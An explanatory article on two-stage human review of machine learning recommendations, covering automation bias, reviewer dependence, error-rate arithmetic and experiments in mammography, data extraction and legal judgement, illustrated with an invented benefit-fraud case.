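# Two-stage human review of machine learning recommendations

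## What is two-stage review of a model's recommendation?

Two-stage review is a way of checking decisions that start with a recommendation from a machine learning model, a program trained on past cases to sort new ones. The model might flag a scan as suspicious or a claim as probably false. A person, the *first reviewer*, checks the recommendation and judges the case. A *second reviewer*, either one expert or a panel, then checks the first reviewer's judgement.

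The New York police department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes a process in which software proposes candidates for an unknown face and a trained investigator compares them with the image. Other investigators then review any possible match, and a supervisor gives or refuses final approval. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes the European standard for breast screening, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third decides when they disagree. This standard does not call for a model, so much of the evidence from breast screening concerns how one human reader treats another's verdict.

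### An invented benefit case

Suppose that Dana Reyes receives a housing benefit of £600 a month. Every night a model compares all current claims with payroll and address records and scores each one for risk of fraud. It gives Reyes's claim a high score and flags it, because a payroll record shows wages that Reyes never declared. The flag is wrong because the wages belong to somebody else with the same name and date of birth, but nobody in the benefit office knows this.

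The model uses only those records and cannot stop a payment. But it determines which claims a person will open, because the office pays unflagged claims automatically. The first reviewer, an officer, opens the file and finds the score, the payroll entry behind it, Reyes's application and some old letters. The officer may clear the claim, ask Reyes for payslips or record a finding of fraud. The name and birth date in the payroll entry match Reyes's, so the officer records a finding of fraud.

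The finding goes to a panel of three senior officials. They read the officer's reasons and the attached documents, and they may uphold the finding, reverse it or send it back for further enquiry. Payment stops only if they uphold it. They cannot change the score at which the model flags a claim, and they never see the claims the model passed or the officer cleared. Reyes can appeal afterwards, but an appeal is not part of the two stages and happens only if Reyes brings one.

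*Framing* is what the model's output fixes before review starts: the question, the options, the evidence shown and the default answer. In Reyes's case, the panel has to decide whether Reyes committed fraud, when the useful question is whether the payroll record is about Reyes at all. The panel sees only the evidence that raised the flag, and the finding stands if the panel does nothing.

Some real benefit offices work differently. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains that the model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides before any money goes out. The employee is not told the risk score or that a model made the referral, and the department mixes in control cases to counter human bias. Claimants have the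 ordinary right of appeal. In an October written answer to Parliament, *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It is also testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### How the first reviewer can go wrong

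The officer in the invented case may have weighed the evidence and misjudged it, or may have relied on the flag instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. Relying on a machine's output in this way is called *automation bias*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

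Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, as the officer did with Reyes. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the office keeps paying on an undetected fraud. Having an aid can make people miss more problems than they would through ordinary lapses of attention. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with an automated aid that called out events and some without. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. Over all 100 events the aided students still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84, which is one reason organisations keep such aids. The experiment covers only the link between the machine and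 the first reviewer.

In the invented case the panel has no chance of repairing an omission error, because no unflagged claim ever reaches it.

Two further terms describe the result of a review rather than the reviewer's state of mind. *Over-reliance* is accepting the model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes good practice, which lies between the two, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Usage varies, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely. Separating automation bias from over-reliance is useful in practice because a count of wrong decisions can miss the bias. An officer who approves every flag unread shows automation bias even on days when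 every flag is right. An officer who carefully checks a forged payslip and believes it has over-relied without that bias.

### Five forms of second review

The office could organise its second stage in several ways, and they differ in what the panel knows, which cases it gets and when.

1. In open verification, the panel reads the officer's finding and says whether it agrees. This is the form in the invented case.
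2. In a blind second judgement, the panel receives the file without the officer's verdict and reaches its own. A stricter version also hides the model's flag and score.
3. In arbitration, two officers judge the claim, and a further expert or panel decides if they disagree or if one of them has flagged the case for it.
4. In group discussion to consensus, the officer and the panel talk the case through until they share a conclusion.
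5. In later audit, the office carries out the officer's decision at once, and auditors examine a sample of finished cases afterwards.

*Blind review* is review by someone who has not seen the earlier verdict, whether the model's, the first reviewer's or both. One service can use both open and blind reading. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, followed 1,119,191 women through 43 English screening centres and found that the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision for 34.2 per cent of them. The software showed only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. In a benefit office, hiding the verdict may not be enough. If the panel receives only findings of fraud, it can infer the verdict from receiving the file, so the office would have to mix in claims that officers had cleared, much as the DWP mixes control cases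 into what its employees receive.

Arbitration has its own gap because it can miss errors that both reviewers make. In the screening data of Cooper and colleagues, the two readers disagreed about whether to recall roughly 3.4 per cent of women. Cases usually went to an arbiter because the readers disagreed, although some centres also sent cases where both readers wanted a recall. If both readers overlook the same cancer, no arbiter reviews the case. Likewise, if two officers both trust the payroll entry, Reyes's case never reaches the arbiter.

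Group discussion can also cover cases on which both readers agree. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, describe a weekly meeting at a hospital unit in Bath to discuss every recall, whether one reader or both had proposed it. Over 18 months, the group discussed 395 patients and decided to discharge 183 or return them to routine screening. This is a large effect on outcomes, but the figures don't show how many of the 183 decisions were right. The group also could not catch a cancer that both readers had missed, because it discussed only recalls.

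Organisations also combine the forms. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes a laboratory where a second firearms examiner works without knowing the first one's conclusion. If the two disagree, they discuss their reasons, and a third examiner makes an independent analysis only if they still disagree. Eight of 40 blind verifications led to a discussion, and none needed the third examiner. No model took part, so the figures concern the two human stages.

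A later audit takes place after the office has carried out the decision, so it cannot stop a wrong decision from taking effect. It can show that officers approve flags without reading them, and the office can then retrain them, raise the model's threshold or restore a check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the human agreed with the machine, since any rubber-stamped decisions will be among them. An audit may also prompt the office to reopen the case and pay Reyes the arrears, but Reyes will still have gone months without the rent.

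The British tax authority, HMRC, provides a large-scale example, although it used data matching instead of machine learning. It compared Child Benefit records with airline travel data to find claimants who had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that HMRC dropped an early check of payroll records for the first rollout in 2025, and many more eligible families had their payments suspended. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. It confirmed 38 per cent of the matches it investigated as ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The auditors published their findings in June 2026, which was too late to prevent those suspensions, but the findings can still inform the next rollout.

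Assessing any second stage that acts in time takes two measures. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong judgements reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. The *wrongful overturn rate* is the share of correct judgements that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the panel receives 100 findings of fraud, 20 of them wrong, and reverses 12 of the 20, its catch rate is 60 per cent. If it also reverses 4 of the 80 correct findings, its wrongful overturn rate is 5 per cent, and the office ends with 12 wrong decisions instead of 20. Neither rate means much alone, because a panel that reversed every finding would correct all the wrong ones but also overturn all the correct ones.

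### Random error, shared error and unequal treatment

A panel can catch random mistakes more easily than mistakes shared by everyone in the chain. For example, a panel member can correctly read a date that a tired officer misread. But if the model, the officer and the panel all rely on a payroll record about the wrong person, adding another reader of the same record won't help. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty non-AI accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People kept accepting the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them.

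Most real mistakes fall somewhere between. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* offers a rare measurement, again without a model in the chain. Examiners compared pairs of prints from the same finger and wrongly declared 8.8 per cent of the pairs to be from different fingers. When the same examiners saw the pairs again months later, they repeated 30.1 per cent of those misses. An independent second examiner would have repeated 19 per cent of them, compared with only about 9 per cent if the misses had been wholly random. The difference is a sign of *dependence*, the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the next reviewer more likely to miss the same case.

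An office may wrongly accuse one nationality or age group more often than another, but this pattern appears only across many cases, and each file may look defensible when a panel reads it alone. DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while employees rejected referred requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. The department treated this mismatch as a reason to retrain the model. However, the assessment counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the payment, so any bias that employees shared with the model would look like accuracy.

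"Biased conclusion" can mean either an error that all the reviewers share or unequal treatment of groups, and either can occur without the other. For example, an outdated payroll database may mislead every reviewer but harm all groups equally. One officer's prejudice may harm only one group, and a panel that doesn't share that prejudice might correct the decision.

### A safeguard or a signature

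People who expect a second expert to add a safeguard argue that another person brings fresh attention and different knowledge. The fingerprint results give them some support, since a minority of examiners made a disproportionate share of the misses, and a colleague picked at random would probably be more reliable than one of them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act reflects the same hope. With some exceptions, it requires two people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

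Others expect the second expert to add little. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that a verifier who knows the first examiner's decision tends to reinforce errors, and that the result "falsely suggests corroboration". On this view, open verification could be worse than no second stage, because four names on Reyes's file now support a mistake. *Social loafing*, putting less effort into a task because responsibility for it is shared, would make matters worse, since the officer and the panel would each rely on the other. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. A panel with forty files to clear in an afternoon and no access to the payroll database would fit that description.

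The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has likewise called many common assumptions about human monitoring overly optimistic. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) says the effectiveness of oversight depends on design and practice, so both expectations could be right, in different offices.

Panels differ in whether their verdicts depend on the facts of the claim or on the officer's verdict. The rate of agreement is not enough to tell which, because a panel that upholds 97 findings in 100 may be reviewing excellent officers or may be signing without reading. Telling the two apart requires cases whose true answer is already known.

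## When should a second reviewer reduce errors, in theory?

Suppose an organisation tests its review process on 1,000 cases with known answers. The model's recommendation is wrong in 100 of them. The first reviewer corrects 60 of these mistakes, misses the other 40 and never overturns a correct recommendation. The second reviewer receives 40 wrong judgements and 960 correct ones. If the second reviewer also misses 40 per cent of mistakes, independently of the first, 16 of the 40 wrong judgements remain uncorrected.

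"Independently" means that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss the mistakes the first reviewer missed than the ones the first reviewer caught. Two reviewers who never speak to each other may still not be independent, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 50 of the model's 100 mistakes are easy to spot and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of them, while the other 50 are hard and each reviewer misses 70 per cent. Each reviewer misses 40 of the 100 overall. But the first reviewer's 40 misses consist of 5 easy cases and 35 hard ones, so the second reviewer will miss about 25 of them, instead of the 16 expected if the reviewers were independent. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict would not reduce that number, because neither reviewer in this example has seen the other's verdict.

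### Five levels of dependence

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to estimate how often nuclear power station staff would make a mistake and then fail to catch it. One of their most widely used methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which grew out of reliability studies of nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories. Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in a draft of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final edition followed in 1983. THERP doesn't involve a machine learning model, so it applies only to the link between one person's work and the next person's check.

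An analyst first estimates the basic miss probability, N. This is the chance that the second person would miss a mistake if the first person's work had no bearing on the check. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person misses a mistake that the first person has already missed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write out the five formulas from the final edition. With N at 40 per cent, they give these results for the 40 wrong judgements in the example:

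| Dependence | Chance of a second miss | With N = 0.4 | Wrong judgements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 40% | 16 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 43% | 17 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 49% | 19 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 70% | 28 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 40 |

Every formula is a weighted average of N and 1. Under high dependence, it is as if the second reviewer had a one-in-two chance of automatically repeating the first reviewer's miss on each of the 40 files, and otherwise judged the case afresh. That chance is one in seven under moderate dependence and one in twenty under low dependence.

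Low and moderate dependence add only one and three errors respectively here because the second reviewer was already mediocre. A reviewer who misses 1 per cent of mistakes would leave less than one of the 40 errors if independent, about two under low dependence and about 20 under high dependence. An excellent reviewer who depends heavily on the first therefore leaves more errors than an independent one who misses 40 per cent. So an organisation may gain more by giving the second reviewer a separate source of evidence than by finding someone more senior to read the same file.

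Swain and Guttmann thought it very unusual for a person who checks a colleague's work to be fully independent. They thought complete dependence was also uncommon, though less so. In their view, dependence rises when the tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people are alike in status, training and responsibility. In an example accident in the NRC's companion guide, several people would probably gather in the control room. The guide gives credit for no more than three licensed operators, because staff are likely to follow the supervisor's "line of thought".

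Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. Somebody who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction will probably repeat any mistake, so Swain and Guttmann rate the dependence as high. Adding upwards the second time lowers the dependence, although a badly written 3 may still be misread as an 8. If the person waits a day and doesn't look at the earlier work, the second calculation is practically independent of the first. But a person who misread an ambiguous instruction the first time is likely to misread it again the next day. And if a client gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm can't catch the error however well it calculates. The payroll record in Dana Reyes's case resembles that expense record.

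In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician uses test equipment to calibrate three instruments. If the technician had an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting each one wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But setting up the test equipment wrongly at the start would spoil all three calibrations. They put the chance of a faulty set-up at 1 in 100, and the chance that the technician then fails to become suspicious at 1 in 10. The chance of getting all three wrong is therefore 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the independent figure. A model's wrong recommendation can have the same effect when everyone who reviews the case starts from it.

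### How good are the dependence figures?

Swain and Guttmann set the three middle levels by judgement. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave combined error rates too low to believe, and roughly equal quarters of the range from N to 1 because they made low dependence too different from none. They settled on values about 5, 15 and 50 per cent of the way from N to 1, called them "interim values" and advised analysts to use real data wherever it existed. Yang and Park point out that engineers have applied the equations unchanged for over four decades. In 2021 the NRC published a newer dependency model, in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the context of later actions.

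Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from data. Student operators started up a simulated reactor, and the researchers counted how often a student who failed one action also failed a later one. Estimated dependence for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. For comparison, THERP sets moderate dependence at 14 per cent and high dependence at 50 per cent. The estimates are preliminary and probably overstate average dependence, because each of the eight pairs had at least one trial in which both actions failed. Six of the estimates rest on a single such trial. The estimates also describe successive actions by the same person, and a separate checker may behave quite differently.

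The fingerprint study of repeated decisions allows a rough estimate for two people. Yang and Park's formula turns its 8.8 per cent miss rate, and the 19 per cent of misses that a second examiner would repeat, into dependence of about 11 per cent:

(0.19 − 0.088) / (1 − 0.088) ≈ 0.11

That lies between THERP's low and moderate levels of dependence, even though the examiners worked separately. At least for fingerprints, it is a reasonable guess at how much dependence remains when an organisation hides the first verdict from the second reviewer.

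Dependence can also be negative, meaning that an error makes a later success more likely. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) contrasts the usual practice in human reliability analysis with the full range of probabilistic dependence, including negative dependence. Swain and Guttmann set negative dependence aside because they considered it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power station. A review service might try to create it by pairing a first reviewer who knows housing law with a second who knows payroll systems. The second may then be strongest on exactly the cases that the first gets wrong, in which case fewer than 16 errors would remain.

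### The break-even condition

The calculation so far assumes that the second reviewer makes no new mistakes, but a real reviewer will sometimes overturn a correct judgement. If this happens 2 per cent of the time, about 19 of the 960 correct judgements become errors. The total is then 35 errors with an independent reviewer, 39 under moderate dependence and 47 under high dependence, compared with 40 after the first reviewer alone. Under moderate dependence, 1,000 extra readings remove only about one error. Under high dependence, the organisation would do better to stop after the first reviewer.

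The general condition is short. Let p be the share of judgements that are wrong when they reach the second reviewer, c the catch rate and w the wrongful overturn rate. Without a second reviewer the error rate is p. With one, it is the wrong judgements that survive plus the correct ones that the reviewer spoils:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

This is smaller than p only when

pc > (1 − p)w

A second review reduces errors only if the share of first decisions that are wrong, times the catch rate, exceeds the share that are right, times the wrongful overturn rate. In the example, the share wrong (p) is 0.04 and the wrongful overturn rate (w) is 0.02, so the catch rate has to be above 48 per cent. The independent reviewer exceeds this threshold by catching 60 per cent. The reviewer who faced a mixture of easy and hard cases catches only 15 of the 40 errors, or 37.5 per cent. That reviewer would increase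 the number of errors from 40 to 44, despite never having seen the first reviewer's verdict.

The second reviewer in this example reduces errors only if they are more than 24 times as likely to reverse a wrong judgement as a correct one, because correct judgements outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. The required ratio rises as the first reviewer improves. If the first reviewer had missed only 10 of the model's mistakes, the ratio would be 99 to 1, and an independent second reviewer with the same 60 and 2 per cent rates would raise the number of errors from 10 to about 24. The required ratio is lower where errors are common. It was only 4 to 1 for the benefit panel that received 20 wrong findings in every 100. This is a reason to send the second reviewer only the kinds of case that often go wrong.

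The harm under high dependence depends on the assumption that the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's misses but still overturns correct judgements at the full 2 per cent. That could happen if the same misleading document fooled both reviewers in the wrong cases, while the second made separate mistakes in the others. But a reviewer who defers to the first would also defer on correct judgements. Swain and Guttmann also give formulas for success after success, which under high dependence halve the wrongful overturn rate to 1 per cent, giving a total of about 38 errors instead of 47. Such deference shrinks the benefit of a good second reviewer towards zero and wastes the salary, but it doesn't add errors by itself.

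A second review may add errors indirectly if the first reviewer relaxes because somebody else will check. Experimenters have measured this effect, called social loafing, in other settings. Even if the second reviewer is fully independent, the whole benefit disappears once the first reviewer misses 53 of the model's mistakes instead of 40.

A similar balance applies to the model and the first reviewer. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, analyse a system in which an algorithm ranks a set of options and shows the top few to a person, who must pick one of those shown. The pair does better than the algorithm alone when the total probability of "good events", in which the person corrects a wrong first choice by the algorithm, exceeds that of "bad events", in which the person replaces a right one with a wrong one.

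In the main model of error, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of options it puts in the wrong order. If the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and rank the options independently, showing the person exactly two options always helps. If the algorithm's order instead pulls the person's ranking towards it, the joint system always performs strictly worse. These are mathematical results about idealised rankers, so they don't measure how strongly an algorithm's order influences real reviewers.

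### Why averaging leaves a shared bias in place

Some panels pool their members' opinions instead of letting one person overrule another. Suppose that each reviewer scores every recommendation in the 1,000 cases from 0 to 100 for how far the evidence supports it, and the organisation averages the scores. Each score differs from the correct one for two reasons. One is a bias b, which all the reviewers share. The other is an individual error that is zero on average, with variance σ², and with a correlation of ρ between any two reviewers. For n reviewers, the expected squared error of the average score is

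b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The error of the average is b plus the average of the individual errors. Because the individual errors have mean zero, the expected squared error is b² plus the variance of their average. That variance is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n², which simplifies to σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

Suppose every reviewer rates the model's recommendations an average of 10 points too high, individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between reviewers' individual errors, ρ, is 0.25. The expected squared error is then 500 with one reviewer, 350 with two and 230 with ten, and it cannot fall below 200 however many reviewers are added. Half of that 200 comes from the shared bias, and the other half comes from the part of the individual errors that reviewers tend to have in common. In points, the typical error falls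 from about 22 with one reviewer to 19 with two, and never below 14.

The two parts of the floor, bias and correlated errors, need different remedies. Once the organisation has measured the bias on cases with known answers, it can subtract 10 points from every score. It can also look for reviewers with a different bias. If one of two reviewers has none, the average is only 5 points too high and the bias term drops from 100 to 25. But if everyone on a panel scores one nationality 10 points too harshly, adding more reviewers with the same bias won't reduce the gap, and finding it takes many cases. The organisation can't subtract correlated errors, because they push some scores up and others down, but it can make them less correlated by giving reviewers different evidence.

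Yes-or-no decisions can have the same kind of floor, but adding only a second reviewer won't reveal it. For simplicity, THERP's analysts assume that only the immediately preceding task affects the next one, which Swain and Guttmann admit is not entirely valid. Under that assumption, each highly dependent reviewer passes on 70 per cent of the wrong judgements, ignoring any correct ones that are wrongly overturned. The 40 wrong judgements fall to 28 after the second reviewer, about 20 after the third and fewer than 7 after the sixth. But the dependence may instead exist because half of the 40 cases contain evidence that misleads every reviewer. The second reviewer would then still leave 28 errors and the third would leave 23, but the number would never fall below 20. Because both explanations predict 28 errors after the second reviewer, an organisation that has stopped there cannot tell whether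 a third would be worth paying for.

*Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a blog post by the consultancy Human Reliability, recounts a story about an organisation that kept adding checks of the same item until it had seven, and still had the problem. The author admits that the number may have grown as the story was retold. The checkers all worked together at the same time, so their checks were far from independent.

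### Who has to agree

The count of 16 surviving errors at the start of the example is correct only if the first reviewer's 60 corrections stand. If the second reviewer judged all 1,000 cases afresh and that verdict replaced the first reviewer's, the second reviewer would miss 40 of the model's 100 mistakes, and the organisation would gain nothing from the second review.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining the decisions of people who sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one person approves it. If two independent reviewers each approve a project with probability q, the hierarchy approves it with probability q² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − q)². For any q between 0 and 1, the hierarchy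 approves less often than one reviewer would, and the polyarchy more often. Since this applies to good and bad projects alike, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a single reviewer but rejects more good ones, and a polyarchy does the opposite.

In the 1,000 cases, approval means agreeing to overturn the model. Each hypothetical reviewer catches 60 per cent of the 100 wrong recommendations and overturns 2 per cent of the 900 right ones. The table also includes a vote among three such reviewers.

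| Rule for overturning the model | Model's mistakes left | Correct recommendations overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Both must agree | 64 | fewer than 1 | 64 |
| Either may overturn | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Majority of three | 35 | 1 | 36 |

Of the two-person rules, letting either reviewer overturn gives the lowest total error. But if a wrongful overturn does twice as much damage as a mistake left in place, that rule becomes the worst in the table, and requiring both reviewers to agree is better than relying on one. The choice depends on which error the organisation minds more. In Reyes's benefit office, payment stops only if the officer and the panel both find fraud, which makes the process a hierarchy for stopping payments. If the panel judged independently, this rule would protect innocent claimants better than an officer acting alone but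 would let more real fraud continue. If the panel always agreed with the officer, the decisions would be the same as the officer's alone.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the analysis to committees. They work out the best size and level of consensus, and weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost. Arbitration gives the result of a three-person vote with fewer readings, because the third person reads only the disputed cases, about 83 of the 1,000 with the rates in the example. Compared with a single reviewer, arbitration adds 1,083 readings and avoids about 22 errors, or roughly 50 extra readings per error avoided.

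That calculation assumes that all three people judge independently and that every mistake is equally easy to spot. With the earlier mixture of easy and hard mistakes, a majority vote of three would leave 41 of the model's 100 mistakes uncorrected, compared with 40 for one reviewer. On a hard case, each person is more likely to be wrong than right, and the majority is even more likely to be wrong. The vote would still cut wrongful overturns from 18 to 1, so its entire benefit would come from protecting recommendations that were already correct.

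## How well does the first reviewer correct a wrong recommendation?

The second reviewer receives two kinds of mistake: wrong recommendations that the first reviewer accepted, and correct ones that the first reviewer overturned. In the 1,000 invented cases, the first reviewer corrected 60 per cent of the model's mistakes and overturned no correct recommendations, which was a generous assumption. The experiments below measure how real people do, but none of them includes a second reviewer.

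### Wrong advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that doctors use to describe breast images and decide what to do next. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed that an AI system had produced it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

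| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The middle column shows the opposite error. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists still chose another category about one time in five. If they had copied all 40 suggestions, they would have been right 70 per cent of the time. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers were right about 62 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 64 per cent and the very experienced 71 per cent. Only the very experienced readers met the break-even condition, by about one percentage point.

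These figures probably don't apply to a working clinic. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the readings had no clinical consequences and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The very experienced group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists also saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of those 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without one.

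In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then interpreted them again six weeks later with a commercial product that marks suspicious regions. The product had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and had marked something on 14 normal ones. The readers made omission errors on the cancers the product had missed. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) on these cases fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it.

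Readers did better with the AI, however, on normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked. Their median specificity, the share they correctly judged normal, rose from 21 to 39 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology press, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did after the AI had placed three marks on it. Readers may find it easier to inspect and dismiss a mark than to keep searching an unmarked image.

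The order of the rounds could also explain the lower sensitivity and higher specificity. Every reader did the unaided round first, and readers may have become less likely to recall women by the second round, regardless of the AI. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as observing that the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong.

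### Checking figures extracted by an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested far more people on easier material. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had chosen it themselves. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers scored the last seven tables, which came with four wrong figures and three right ones.

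All participants had to mark wrong figures as wrong, and half also had to type in the correct value. With this small extra task, people let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer right ones. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it, and a regression that controlled for other factors found no difference. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would have thought the requirement harmless, although more of the AI's errors were getting past its reviewers. A benefit office would create the same imbalance if its officers had to justify overriding a flag but could confirm one with a click. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

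Participants caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. On one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. As in the earlier calculation with easy and hard mistakes, a second crowdworker would probably get the same tables wrong as the first.

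Half of the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, but this had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports other experiments in which participants with money at stake overrode the AI's advice more often and gave more accurate answers. The two results are compatible if money helps only when reviewers could find the right answer by trying harder, since a bonus would not teach crowdworkers carbon accounting during a ten-table task.

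A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. The sceptics caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In the final version of the study, Beck and colleagues report that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed from the enthusiasts in other ways that matter. They did randomize whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, and this made no difference.

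### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's answer distorts a reviewer's judgement, one remedy is to have the reviewer judge first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 people from Spain, few of whom had any background in law. Each person read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, a supposed AI system gave a verdict opposite to the one the statements supported. One group saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the verdict no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's verdict and confirming or changing it.

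In the case where the AI's verdict was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged it before seeing that verdict gave the right answer, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen it. But most of this advantage disappeared when people had to confirm or change the AI's verdict. Only 43.2 per cent of those who had judged first got this step right, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

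Only 25 of the 150 participants ended this step with the AI's wrong verdict, and 58 chose the right one. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", a compromise between the AI and the witnesses.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, replaced the three options for a person's own judgement with a scale from 0 to 100. In the three cases where the AI's verdict was wrong, people who judged before seeing the verdict put the probability of guilt at 18 on average when the statements pointed to innocence, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage of judging first again disappeared once the AI's verdict was on the screen, when about 30 per cent of each group got all three of these cases right.

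Experts may hold on to a first judgement more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and others saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds. They agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who ignored it missed chances to correct their own mistakes. But the radiologists who saw its assessment from the start gained only marginally, because they also followed its mistakes.

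Expertise, the default answer, or both may explain the difference between the two studies. Agudo's participants had to confirm or modify the AI's verdict, whereas the veterinary radiologists' own diagnoses stood unless they revised them. A service that makes its reviewers judge first may therefore lose the benefit of doing so if its software then presents the model's answer as the default.

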